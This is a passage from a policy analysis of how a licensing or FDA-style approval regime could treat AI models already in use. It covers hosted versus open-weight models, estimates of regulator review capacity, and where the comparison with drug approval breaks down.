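| Exemption until modification | Exempt until its developer changes it substantially | The original file stays exempt | Exempt until the cloud company changes it substantially |
| Deemed licence with conditions | Developer must test and monitor it | Publisher can test it but cannot monitor copies | Cloud company must test and monitor it |
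| Application deadline | Probably retired before the deadline | Publisher applies or removes the download; copies keep running | Comes off sale unless the cloud company applies |
| Call-in by capability | Reviewed if it is capable enough | Regulator can test it freely but cannot recall copies | Needs its own test |
| Licence held by the developer | Covered from the first day | Publisher covered; other people's copies are not | Covered only if the law also licenses hosts |

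None of the five designs lets a regulator control a private copy of Juniper. CodeJuniper is easier to control because a known company runs it on known servers. Most users of an old open-weight model may reach it through a company like this rather than download it. Whether the law covers hosts could therefore matter more than which design Congress chooses.

### How many models could a regulator review?

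The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, according to *Certified Safe*. An AI regulator would probably start much smaller. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. That is $100 million a year, or $1 million per reviewer if the centre employed 100, and it would also have to pay for computing, security and the centre's other work.

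Suppose 100 reviewers work in teams of five, and each team takes three months to review a model. The 20 teams would finish 80 reviews a year. Suppose also that the law covers 60 existing models (45 hosted and 15 open-weight) and that companies submit 50 new or substantially modified models a year. If the regulator reviews those 50 first, it can review 30 existing models a year and finish all 60 in two years.

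Apart from the budget, all these figures are assumptions. The result depends heavily on how long a review takes:

| Reviewers | Months per model | Reviews a year | Left for existing models | Time to review 60 existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 240 | 190 | About 4 months |
| 100 | 3 | 80 | 30 | 2 years |
| 100 | 6 | 40 | None | Never |
| 200 | 6 | 80 | 30 | 2 years |

In the third case, the regulator cannot even keep up with new models, and its backlog grows by ten a year.

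If hosted models were retired as fast as in the median case for Claude, about 37 of the 45 would be gone after a year. The regulator would be left with 23 existing models, which it could review in about nine months at 30 a year. An application deadline one year after the law took effect would therefore save a lot of work. But nobody would review any existing model during that year, so the regulator would need to call in the most worrying ones early.

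The number of new applications could easily exceed 50. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities then expected from 10²⁶ operations of training would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. If that is roughly right, many small companies could build such models, and a regulator would have to raise its threshold or review far more models.

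Hiring may be harder than finding the money. *Certified Safe* says about 5 percent of people with AI PhDs work for the government, compared with about 9 percent of all PhD holders. It suggests that trusted developers could run some automated tests themselves, which would save staff but make it easier to cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests. Automated tests get cheaper per run as they are reused, because much of the cost is in creating them.

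For comparison, the FDA averaged about 205 final decisions a year in its drug review. Its staff could build on existing ratings from outside experts, but AI reviewers would start with nothing comparable.

### What advocates and critics say about existing models

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Advocates of such systems usually focus on future models. In *Certified Safe*, regulation begins when a developer applies for permission to train a model and continues with tests during training, so a model already in use has missed both stages.

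The treatment of models already in use hardly mattered when the proposal appeared in 2024. *Certified Safe* reported no known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level would have exempted every model on sale. Developers have since trained larger models, and a law passed now would need an explicit transition rule.

Some advocates of licensing would exempt open-weight models that are already public, because they think recalling them is impossible and want to stop future releases from being more dangerous. That seems right for private copies. But an exemption for the model itself would also protect a cloud company selling access to it, which a regulator could reach quite easily. Some advocates have also proposed a fast exemption for models that meet the legal definition but are clearly not dangerous. Many older models might qualify.

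Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected to the June 2026 shutdown partly because it came after release and so disrupted customers. A licensing law that covered existing models would also take effect after their release, so part of this objection would still apply. But a published standard and a date set in advance would give customers time to switch to other models.

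Carpenter and Ezell doubted that approval regulation suits AI at all. *Certified Safe* quotes their description of an "inapposite mapping" between AI and the "world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval normally works. It agrees that AI's risks are hard to quantify, but argues that regulation might still succeed without precise figures. Data from years of use could help a little in quantifying the risks of existing models, but would still not cover rare catastrophes.

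### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug that the FDA judged in 1984 could be chemically the same as the one it had approved in the 1950s. AI products change far faster. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new releases or features on three days in the first week of November.

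Test results also go out of date. Developers outgrow most AI benchmarks within a few years, and better software can make an unchanged model more capable. The FDA normally did not have to review a drug again after finding it effective. *Certified Safe* would require repeated tests of what an AI model could do, though not regular renewal of its approval. Existing models would need the same repeated tests, so reviewing the backlog once would not be enough.

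The standard of proof differs even more. Drug reviewers had to decide whether a medicine did what its label claimed, and the FDA eventually specified what kind of trial would show that. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a model could cause serious harm in any of an enormous number of situations. A thousand failed attempts to get help with a weapon would not prove the model safe, because a later attempt could succeed, and one success would be enough to prove a danger.

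Other safety regulators sometimes set much clearer limits. According to *Certified Safe*, the FAA caps the expected number of casualties from certain hazards in commercial space launches at 0.0001. Nobody can reliably calculate such a number for a language model. A law could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, but developers and regulators will disagree about what is practicable.

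In the drug review, a product without good evidence lost its approval. Applying that rule to AI before anyone had agreed what counted as good evidence could remove nearly every existing model from use. A regulator that wanted to avoid that might accept weak tests and approve nearly all of them. Congress or the regulator would have to decide what evidence is good enough, at least for the most serious dangers, before an application deadline could work.

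A recall would also work less well for an open-weight model than for a drug, because deleting one copy of the model achieves almost nothing. When the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, they recovered the 234 gallons that remained, and each bottle they found made the public safer.

Hosted models, however, are in some ways easier to review and withdraw than drugs. Clinical trials can take ten years, while many tests of a finished AI model need only computers and people to run them. The developer can correct a fault for every customer at once and can usually offer a replacement if the old model fails its review. The FDA could do neither when it found that a pill already in millions of homes did not work.
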